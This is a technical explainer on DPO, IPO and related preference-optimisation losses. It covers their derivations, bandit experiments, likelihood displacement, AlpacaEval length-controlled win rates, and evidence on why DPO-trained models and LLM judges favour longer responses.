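# DPO, IPO and related preference losses: win rate and response length

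## Background: preference pairs, reference models and win rates

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are two methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model's probabilities towards the better answer and away from the worse one. DPO dates from 2023 and spread quickly because it is far simpler to implement than earlier reinforcement learning methods. Researchers usually report the result as a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of a fixed competitor. Models trained this way also tend to write longer answers, and many judges favour long answers, so a higher win rate can come from better answers, longer ones, or both.

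### Preference pairs and log-probabilities

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Products of hundreds of such numbers become too small to handle, so software uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, in this case −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. No term in the sum can be above zero, so long responses usually have much lower log-probabilities than short ones. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139.

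Preference training compares the probabilities that two models give the same response. The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model is a fixed copy, normally of the policy before training. If training raises the first two token probabilities in the example to 0.6 and 0.3, the response's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.162. The log-ratio is the log of the new probability over the old, log(0.162/0.09), or 0.59. It is also a sum over tokens, 0.18 + 0.41 + 0. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO in practice uses this sum over the whole sequence.

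A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one chosen and one rejected. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and it measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The label records only which response was preferred, not by how much or why.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty

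To get from such labels to something a model can optimise, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, follow earlier work in assuming that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model turns two rewards into a probability of winning:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, each response wins half the time. The response with the higher reward wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. For one response to always win, the gap would have to be infinite, and DPO and IPO differ most on pairs like this.

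The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the labels. It then trains the policy to earn high reward while staying near the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and both averages are over responses that the policy generates. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is thus the policy's average log-ratio, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to, so a policy that strays far from such text can get meaningless high scores. Without a penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

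An example with two possible responses shows the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Response A has reward 1, response B has reward 0, and the reference model produces each half the time. A policy identical to the reference has no penalty and scores 0.5. A policy that always produces A earns a reward of 1 but has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 1 it scores only 0.31, which is worse than no training. The best policy at that setting produces A 73% of the time and scores 0.62. At β = 0.1 the penalty is small, and the best policy produces A more than 99.99% of the time. The 73% matches the Bradley-Terry figure for a reward gap of 1 because the two formulas are linked, and DPO uses this link to avoid needing a separate reward model.

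### Stored pairs and repeated rounds

DPO and IPO are offline losses. A loss is a number that training minimizes, and an offline loss needs only stored preference pairs, so the policy generates no text during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. The researchers add that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from another model. When that model is unavailable, they first train a substitute reference model on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the model that generated the data.

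As the policy changes, the responses in the stored pairs resemble its current outputs less and less, and the labels don't cover its new behavior. Lambert lists this among the main reasons DPO-like methods tend to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, though he also thinks the choice of loss matters far less than the starting model and the data.

Iterated training is one remedy. In each round, the current policy generates new responses, a person or a preference model labels them, and the policy trains on the new pairs with the same offline loss as before, so the labels apply to its own recent output. However, a quirk of the preference model, such as a bias toward long answers, can affect training again in every round.

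### AlpacaEval 2 and its two win rates

*AlpacaEval*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), is a widely used automatic benchmark for chat models. Its second version, from January 2024, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The model under test answers each prompt. The judge receives that answer and the baseline's in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

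Length moves this number a great deal. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. To correct for this they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ)

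The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. θ is the model's general strength against the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdict for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the average, over all prompts, of the judge's preference as predicted by the fitted formula with the length term set to zero.

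As a hypothetical example, suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 0.8, the prompt has neutral difficulty, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts that the model has a 53% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers this to 38%.

With the concise and detailed prompts, the baseline's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. One DPO-trained Mistral model fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. It also picked the best of 16 samples, and its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's. A 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

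The length-controlled win rate is still an estimate, and people can still game it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved it between 23% and 29% for one DPO-trained 8B model by changing only the requested length. Dubois and colleagues gamed it more crudely by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answers were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Constraining φ reduced it to 12.2%.

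It is also unclear what the length correction should remove, because human annotators favor longer answers too. In AlpacaEval's own data, they chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, and an earlier GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the human figure reflects how they collected the verdicts more than a real preference. But a longer answer can contain more of what the user wanted, and a regression on length cannot separate useful content from padding.

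AlpacaEval 2 relies on a GPT-4 Turbo preview that OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists as shut down in 2026. Newer models therefore cannot get a strictly comparable score, and published AlpacaEval 2 scores are best compared with one another.

### How much of DPO's gain was length

A second way to control for length is to change the baseline. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer each of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts five times, once in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with the baseline answer from the same band. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models published with and without DPO training, on both AdapAlpaca and the ordinary AlpacaEval.

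| TÜLU 2 size | Average words, before and after DPO | Ordinary win rate | Length-matched win rate | Share of gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% (+4.73) | 5.84% → 9.04% (+3.20) | 68% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% (+6.47) | 8.07% → 13.17% (+5.10) | 79% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% (+8.33) | 10.94% → 17.90% (+6.96) | 84% |

DPO lengthened responses by 39% to 45%, and most of the measured gain in win rate remained after matching for length. Matching reduced the gain by about 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points at every model size. This is a larger share of the 7B model's gain only because that model gained the least.

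These shares are rough estimates. Matching also raised the starting win rates, since GPT-4's ordinary answers average 363 words and TÜLU 2's are much shorter, and a one-point gain is a bigger improvement near 4% than near 10%. In log-odds, the scale on which rewards add in the Bradley-Terry model, the surviving shares drop to 53%, 56% and 67%. With 805 prompts, sampling error can reach about one point on a win rate near 10%, so the reduction in DPO's gain at any single model size is weak evidence, but the agreement across three sizes makes it credible. The matching is also inexact, because the baseline answers in the 200–400 word band average 355 words, well above the DPO models' averages. Overall, the results suggest that between half and five-sixths of DPO's gain on these models had nothing to do with length, depending on the model and on whether the gain is measured in percentage points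 or log-odds.

Hu and colleagues also use votes by 25 human evaluators to argue against length-controlled win rates. When GPT-4 answered concisely, people preferred its answers to the standard baseline 10.8% of the time, while the raw win rate was 16.0% and the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. The human and length-controlled figures are not directly comparable, because the evaluators voted on answers of unequal length, whereas the length-controlled figure estimates the win rate if the lengths were equal. Still, the finding shows that a length-controlled win rate poorly predicts which answers people would choose as written.

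### Length bias in later judges

All of these figures use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Later work finds length bias in many newer judges, though its size depends heavily on the judge and the test. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in human judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested models on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would call a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was near neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12, but with only 50 pairs, neither score is clearly different from zero.

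Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length difference and verdict. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. The correlation stayed below 0.011 for every judge, including the same Llama and Gemini models that Soumik found biased. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (November 2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles and found a correlation of about 0.25. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, though the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. When they held all summaries to a fixed length budget, that share fell to 57%.

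Two of those four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, had also been in the group of 21, so newer models alone cannot explain the disagreement. The material being judged probably explains at least part of it. Two competent summaries of the same article are nearly paraphrases of each other, and length can influence the verdict more when the candidates differ in little else. Norman and colleagues also used a single judging prompt. Their result is good evidence that length bias can be negligible in ordinary chat comparisons, but it does little to show that a given judge is free of it in other settings.

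Formatting may now be a bigger problem than length. Four of Soumik's five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, and this preference was stronger than any they showed about length, reaching +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length-controlled win rates do not correct for this, although Dubois and colleagues note that a formatting term could be added to their regression.

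## The DPO and IPO objectives, worked on a pair where one response always wins

DPO and IPO both train on the margin of each preference pair. The DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at one finite margin. The losses differ because the two methods reward a near-certain win by different amounts, which matters most when the same response wins every comparison in a pair.

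### From reward maximisation to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised reward objective. For a single prompt x, it is one average over the policy's own responses:

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. To see why π* is best, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

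β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. In the earlier two-response example at β = 1, Z is 0.5e + 0.5, or 1.86. This gives the same 73% for response A (0.5e/1.86) and the same best score of 0.62 (log 1.86).

For a real language model this formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible text to find Z(x). DPO runs it backwards. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

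r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

A response's reward is therefore β times its log-ratio under the optimal policy, plus a normaliser term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so this term cancels. The reward gap is then βm, where m is the margin of the chosen response's log-ratio over the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so dropping the term changes neither.

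The last step is to treat the policy in training as the optimal policy for some unknown reward, and to fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. The Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label is σ(βm), and the loss is its negative log:

L_DPO = −log σ(βm) = log(1 + exp(−βm))

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, every margin is zero, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69.

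### The ΨPO objective

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replace the reward with the preference probability itself. They write p*(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and their general objective, ΨPO, is

maximise E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy generates y. A fixed distribution μ, the source of the responses in the dataset, generates y′. The function Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of a probability, and it sets how much credit the policy receives for a given chance of winning. The average of Ψ over y′ plays the part of the reward, so the closed-form optimum carries over:

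π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] / β)

DPO corresponds to ΨPO with the logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logit of the win probability is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which does not change which policy is best. ΨPO with the logit therefore has the same optimum as both reinforcement learning on the reward and DPO.

The logit stretches the probability scale near 0% and 100%. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% earns about one unit of credit, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. A certain win earns infinite credit. Preference datasets contain many wins that look certain. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that most datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the combined verdict. Even with three raters who each favour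 the same response 80% of the time, all three will choose it in about half of cases.

Reinforcement learning can be trained on the same labels, but Azar and colleagues argue that its separate reward model protects it. Fitting the labels exactly would require an infinite reward gap. In practice the reward model underfits them and gives a finite gap, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

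### The IPO loss and its target margin

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function. The reward g(y) for a response y is then its average chance of beating a response drawn from μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. The objective becomes the policy's win rate against μ minus the KL penalty.

Azar and colleagues derive an offline loss by again comparing the closed-form optimum at two responses, which cancels the normaliser. The optimal margin between y and y′ is (g(y) − g(y′))/β, so the loss can be the squared difference between the policy's margin and that value. They prove that this loss has a single minimum, at the optimal policy, if μ and the reference model can produce the same set of responses.

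The dataset does not contain g. It contains one label per pair, I, which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues show that I/β can stand in for the unknown target. For any one pair the label is wrong on average, because it estimates p*(y ≻ y′) and not the difference in g. The errors cancel over the dataset because the margin is one response's log-ratio minus the other's, and both responses come from the same μ. Each stored pair then counts twice, once as (chosen, rejected) with a target of 1/β, and once in reverse order with a target of 0. The average of the two squared errors is

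½ · [(m − 1/β)² + m²] = (m − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

The target margin, 1/(2β), is the midpoint of the two targets. It is 0.5 at β = 1, 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. At a margin of 5, training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148.

### Two responses, one of which always wins

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, y₁ and y₂. The reference model produces each half the time, the dataset samples them evenly, and raters always prefer y₁. The reward gap is then infinite, so DPO's optimum gives y₂ zero probability for every β.

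IPO compares y₁ with itself half the time, which counts as half a win, and with y₂ the other half, when y₁ always wins. The average chance of winning is therefore 3/4 for y₁ and 1/4 for y₂. The target margin is the difference, 1/2, divided by β, so the probability of y₁ is σ(1/(2β)).

If raters prefer y₁ only 80% of the time, both optima are finite. DPO multiplies the reference odds of y₁ by (0.8/0.2)^(1/β). IPO's gap shrinks to 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the probability of y₁ is σ(0.3/β).

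| Raters preferring y₁ | β | Probability of y₁ under DPO | Probability of y₁ under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.95 |

At an 80% win rate, DPO and IPO differ only in scale, and tuning β can remove the difference. DPO with β = 4.6 reaches the same policy as IPO with β = 1. At 100%, no finite β makes them agree. At the same β, DPO also has a weaker pull towards the reference model than IPO, so a comparison at one shared value doesn't hold the strength of regularization equal.

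Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) extend the point to whole datasets in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They show that with one label per pair, the policy that minimises the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model at any β, whereas the policy that minimises the IPO loss still moves between the reference model and the favourite response as β changes.

Hu, Kong and colleagues also prove a limit shared by both losses. If a loss depends only on the margin and improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also change the policy on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Suppose that raters prefer y₁ 80% of the time and the reference model already produces it 80% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces y₁ 94% of the time under DPO and 84% under IPO. This is a fault if the policy should match the spread of human preferences, as they assume,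 but a developer who wants the most popular answer every time would welcome it.

### Gradients at β = 0.1

Gradient descent increases a pair's margin m by an amount proportional to β · σ(−βm) under DPO and to 1/β − 2m under IPO.

| Margin | Push under DPO | Push under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.050 | +10 |
| 5 | +0.038 | 0 |
| 50 | +0.0007 | −90 |

Only the pattern within each column matters, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall scale of a loss. At the target margin of 5, IPO no longer pushes the margin in either direction, while DPO still pushes it up with three-quarters of its starting strength. At a margin of 50, DPO still pushes the margin up, but with almost no strength, while IPO pushes it down with nine times its starting strength.

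When Rafailov and colleagues removed the σ(−βm) weighting, which makes DPO's push on a pair fade as m grows, the language model could degenerate.

IPO's squared error has a drawback when the policy has moved strongly towards the rejected response. At a margin of −50, the gradient of IPO's loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 110, while DPO's can never exceed β, here 0.1. A few mislabelled pairs on which the policy has learned the opposite preference could therefore dominate the gradient of an IPO batch.

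### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandits, which are decision problems with a few possible responses. The first bandit had three responses and no prompt. The policy had one adjustable number per response, and a softmax turned these numbers into probabilities. They trained the policy with Adam for 18,000 steps, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

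In the first dataset, y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c, and y_a beat y_c, once each. DPO moved all the probability to y_a at every β, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

If the reference model is uniform, IPO's optimum is easy to find by hand. The three pairs can't all have the target margin, because if y_a leads y_b by the target and y_b leads y_c by the target, y_a leads y_c by twice the target. The best compromise is a margin of 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between y_a and y_c. So IPO can miss the target margin on every pair when pairs share responses. The probabilities of y_a, y_b and y_c are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

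The second dataset was meant to test what happens to a response that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that the reference model had no effect on DPO's result at any β, while IPO changed the probability of y_c gradually as β varied. The paper lists only two pairs for this test, y_a beating y_b and y_b beating y_a. Neither pair includes y_c, so neither loss could move it relative to the others, and the list is probably wrong. The general claim is still sound, because DPO's optimum gives zero probability to any response that appears in the data and never wins. Large datasets contain many responses that appear only once and lose.

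A third test used four responses with partly circular preferences. Response y₄ beat each of the others 75% of the time, and y₁ beat y₂ 99% of the time but lost to y₃ and y₄ 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ but DPO favoured y₁, because the 99% figure skewed DPO's result. That DPO result is hard to reconcile with the DPO loss. If all pairs are equally common and the reference model is uniform, DPO's optimum ranks responses by their average chance of winning, which is 0.69 for y₄ and 0.50 for y₁. The average logit also favours y₄. The reported DPO result probably reflects how the researchers sampled the pairs or ran the training, so it is weak evidence about the loss.

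The contrast between DPO and IPO depends on one-sided labels, where one response always wins. Hu, Kong and colleagues reran the three-response test with mixed labels, in which y_a beat y_b two times in three, y_b beat y_c three times in four, and y_a beat y_c six times in seven. Both DPO and IPO moved all the probability to y_a when β was 0.00001 and stayed at the reference model when β was 100.

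### Early stopping

DPO's degenerate optimum lies at an infinite margin, and real training stops long before that. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting. Under plain gradient descent on a single margin at β = 0.1, reaching a margin of 50 takes about 130 times as long as reaching a margin of 5. Adam scales up shrinking gradients and removes much of this slowdown, which helps explain why DPO came so close to its optimum in the bandit experiments.

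Language models usually train for far less time. Chen and colleagues ran DPO for five epochs (passes through the data) on GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, two small open models. In most runs, the loss on held-out pairs was lowest after the first epoch. Hu, Kong and colleagues note that in practice DPO-trained models stay closer to the reference model at higher β, which they attribute to constraints such as early stopping.

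The bandits therefore exaggerate how differently the two losses behave on a language model. They still differ, because how far DPO moves on a one-sided pair depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, while IPO's loss has a built-in stopping point. The bandits cannot show whether this stopping point makes a better chat model, and Azar and colleagues left language-model experiments to future work.

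### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Both losses depend on the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses only through their ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points out that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. Neither loss therefore ensures that the policy stays close to the reference model overall.

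For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.45, the rejected response 0.45, and a third response 0.10. After training on the pair at β = 0.1, the policy gives them 0.20, 0.0013 and 0.80. The margin is 5, so the IPO loss is zero, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. Yet the chosen response is less than half as likely as before, and the policy mostly produces a response that no rater saw. Azar and colleagues give a similar case in an appendix, where the data cover only two of three responses. Infinitely many policies then minimise the IPO loss, so the paper's proof of a single minimum no longer applies.

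In a bandit, a training step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely, because each response has its own parameter. In a neural network, responses share parameters, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the chosen response can become much less likely, even when a language model is trained with DPO on one prompt at a time and both responses are single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts. IPO gave similar results.

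Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a network scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector and compares it with a stored vector for each token. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may be closer to a third token's vector than to the chosen token's.

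A fall in the chosen response's probability is sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it. In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response's probability.

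*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also dropped sharply on test data after DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, to a first approximation, a DPO step raises a response's log-probability in proportion to how far its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. Under this rule, a response that always wins gains at every finite margin. The single-pair collapses that Razin and colleagues measured must therefore come from something the rule leaves out, most likely the shared parameters.

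### Ranking the pair correctly

A positive margin means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The policy can still give the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability.

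Under IPO, a pair can have zero loss and the wrong ranking. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 8 lower than the rejected one's. At β = 0.1, the loss reaches zero once training has raised the difference by the target margin of 5, when the policy is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the reference model favors the rejected response by more than the target margin. A smaller β raises the target for every pair, including those that need no correction. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each pair.

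DPO has no such ceiling, which is an advantage here, but its loss may have to fall very low to correct the ranking. In the same example, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.37. If the reference model's error were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs had much longer responses than the easy ones.

In practice, DPO corrects few wrongly ranked pairs. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that began wrongly ranked were ranked correctly when the held-out loss was lowest. The 7B version of TÜLU 2 with DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly on a separate dataset with several raters per pair. A perfectly optimised model would have reached at least 91%, depending on β. Length explains part of the shortfall, because chosen responses tend to be longer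 and long texts have lower probabilities. Ranking by average log-probability per token raised the score to 53%, still close to chance.

A model with poor ranking accuracy can still be good, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They tracked the win rate of Pythia 2.8B during DPO training, using 500 responses and a GPT-4 judge. Early on, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

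### Which losses optimise win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) offer an explanation for this split. They divide training objectives into those that optimise win rate and those that do not, and place DPO in the second group.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify without further assumptions. An evaluation should give a higher score to a response that raters are more likely to prefer, and it should weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only the average win probability, or the average of some increasing function of it, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it counts stored responses that the model may almost never produce.

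When an objective optimises win rate, any improvement in the objective also improves win rate, and the best solution has the highest possible win rate. With a KL penalty, an improvement is only guaranteed to either raise the win rate or bring the policy closer to the reference model. Reinforcement learning on a Bradley-Terry reward and ΨPO with any increasing Ψ are both objectives of this kind.

IPO starts from an objective in the first group, ΨPO with the identity function, which is win rate minus a penalty. The squared loss it trains on belongs in the second group, with DPO. The DPO and IPO losses can each have the same optimum as an objective in the first group, but before training reaches that optimum, a lower loss can mean a lower win rate.

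One reason is that training uses stored pairs. In the three-response example above, suppose the chosen response always beats the rejected one, and both always beat the third. The IPO loss falls to zero while the policy's win rate against the reference model drops from 50% to about 20%.

Fresh samples do not fully solve this. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case in which the policy generates new responses throughout training. Raters prefer response a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time, and the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. One policy changes these to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another to 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199. Recalculating the example at β = 1 gives the first policy a DPO loss of 0.69 and a win rate of 51%, and the second a loss of 0.86 and a win rate of 78%. The paper gives losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67%, which support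 the same conclusion. The second policy wins far more often but has the higher loss, because DPO penalises it heavily for favouring c over b, even though that comparison hardly matters when the policy mostly produces a.

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia 2.8B, methods that optimise win rate directly often did no better than other methods, although in theory they should. Reinforcement learning fell well short of the win rate that its optimum implied. DPO also fell short at low β but performed about as predicted at higher β. The likely cause is that reinforcement learning is harder to optimise.

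In the same experiments, Zhang and Ranganath trained ΨPO with reinforcement learning using both the identity and the logit. At β = 0.1, with a Bradley-Terry reward model, the identity version won 69.9% of comparisons with the starting model on one dataset, and the logit version won 69.4%. On another dataset, the identity version won 54.3% and the logit version 66.7%. Neither function was consistently better across settings, and how far the training loss fell predicted win rate better than the choice of function or β did. If IPO has a practical advantage over DPO, it is therefore more likely to come from the finite target margin on one-sided labels than from the identity function as a goal.

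Zhang and Ranganath recommend using win rate, not loss, to decide when to stop DPO-style training. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose test loss kept improving after the win rate had started to fall. Stopping by win rate also makes the judge part of training, so a judge that favours long answers will tend to select checkpoints that produce them.

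## Why DPO-trained models write longer responses than their training data

DPO can make a model's answers longer than both the chosen and the rejected responses it trained on. Park, Ermon and colleagues measured this on two datasets of human preferences in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) contains ranked replies from a chat assistant, and Reddit TL;DR contains ranked summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses are only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, at 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens in HH and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR.

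The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on each dataset at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers. On average, the answers were about twice as long as both the chosen and the rejected responses, and a smaller β gave longer answers. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on HH at β = 0.05 and measured an average answer length of 250 tokens. They capped answers at 256 tokens, so most answers probably hit the cap.

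Researchers have offered three compatible explanations: the chosen responses in the data are longer, the loss sums log-ratios over tokens, and the policy extrapolates beyond the lengths it trained on.

### Longer chosen responses in the data

DPO can lower its loss with any feature that helps to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a simplified policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. The margin is then

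m = Σ (change in a feature's weight) × (its value in the chosen response − its value in the rejected one)

The sum includes features that only correlate with raters' preferences as well as features that determine them, so training can give weight to length even if no rater cares about it.

Many raters seem to prefer longer responses. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 identified annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that model judges can have a similar bias.

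Changing the preference labels also changes the length of the trained model's answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of labelling responses, using the DPO loss for both. One always preferred the larger model's response, and the other used GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers around 200 characters longer than the other model's.

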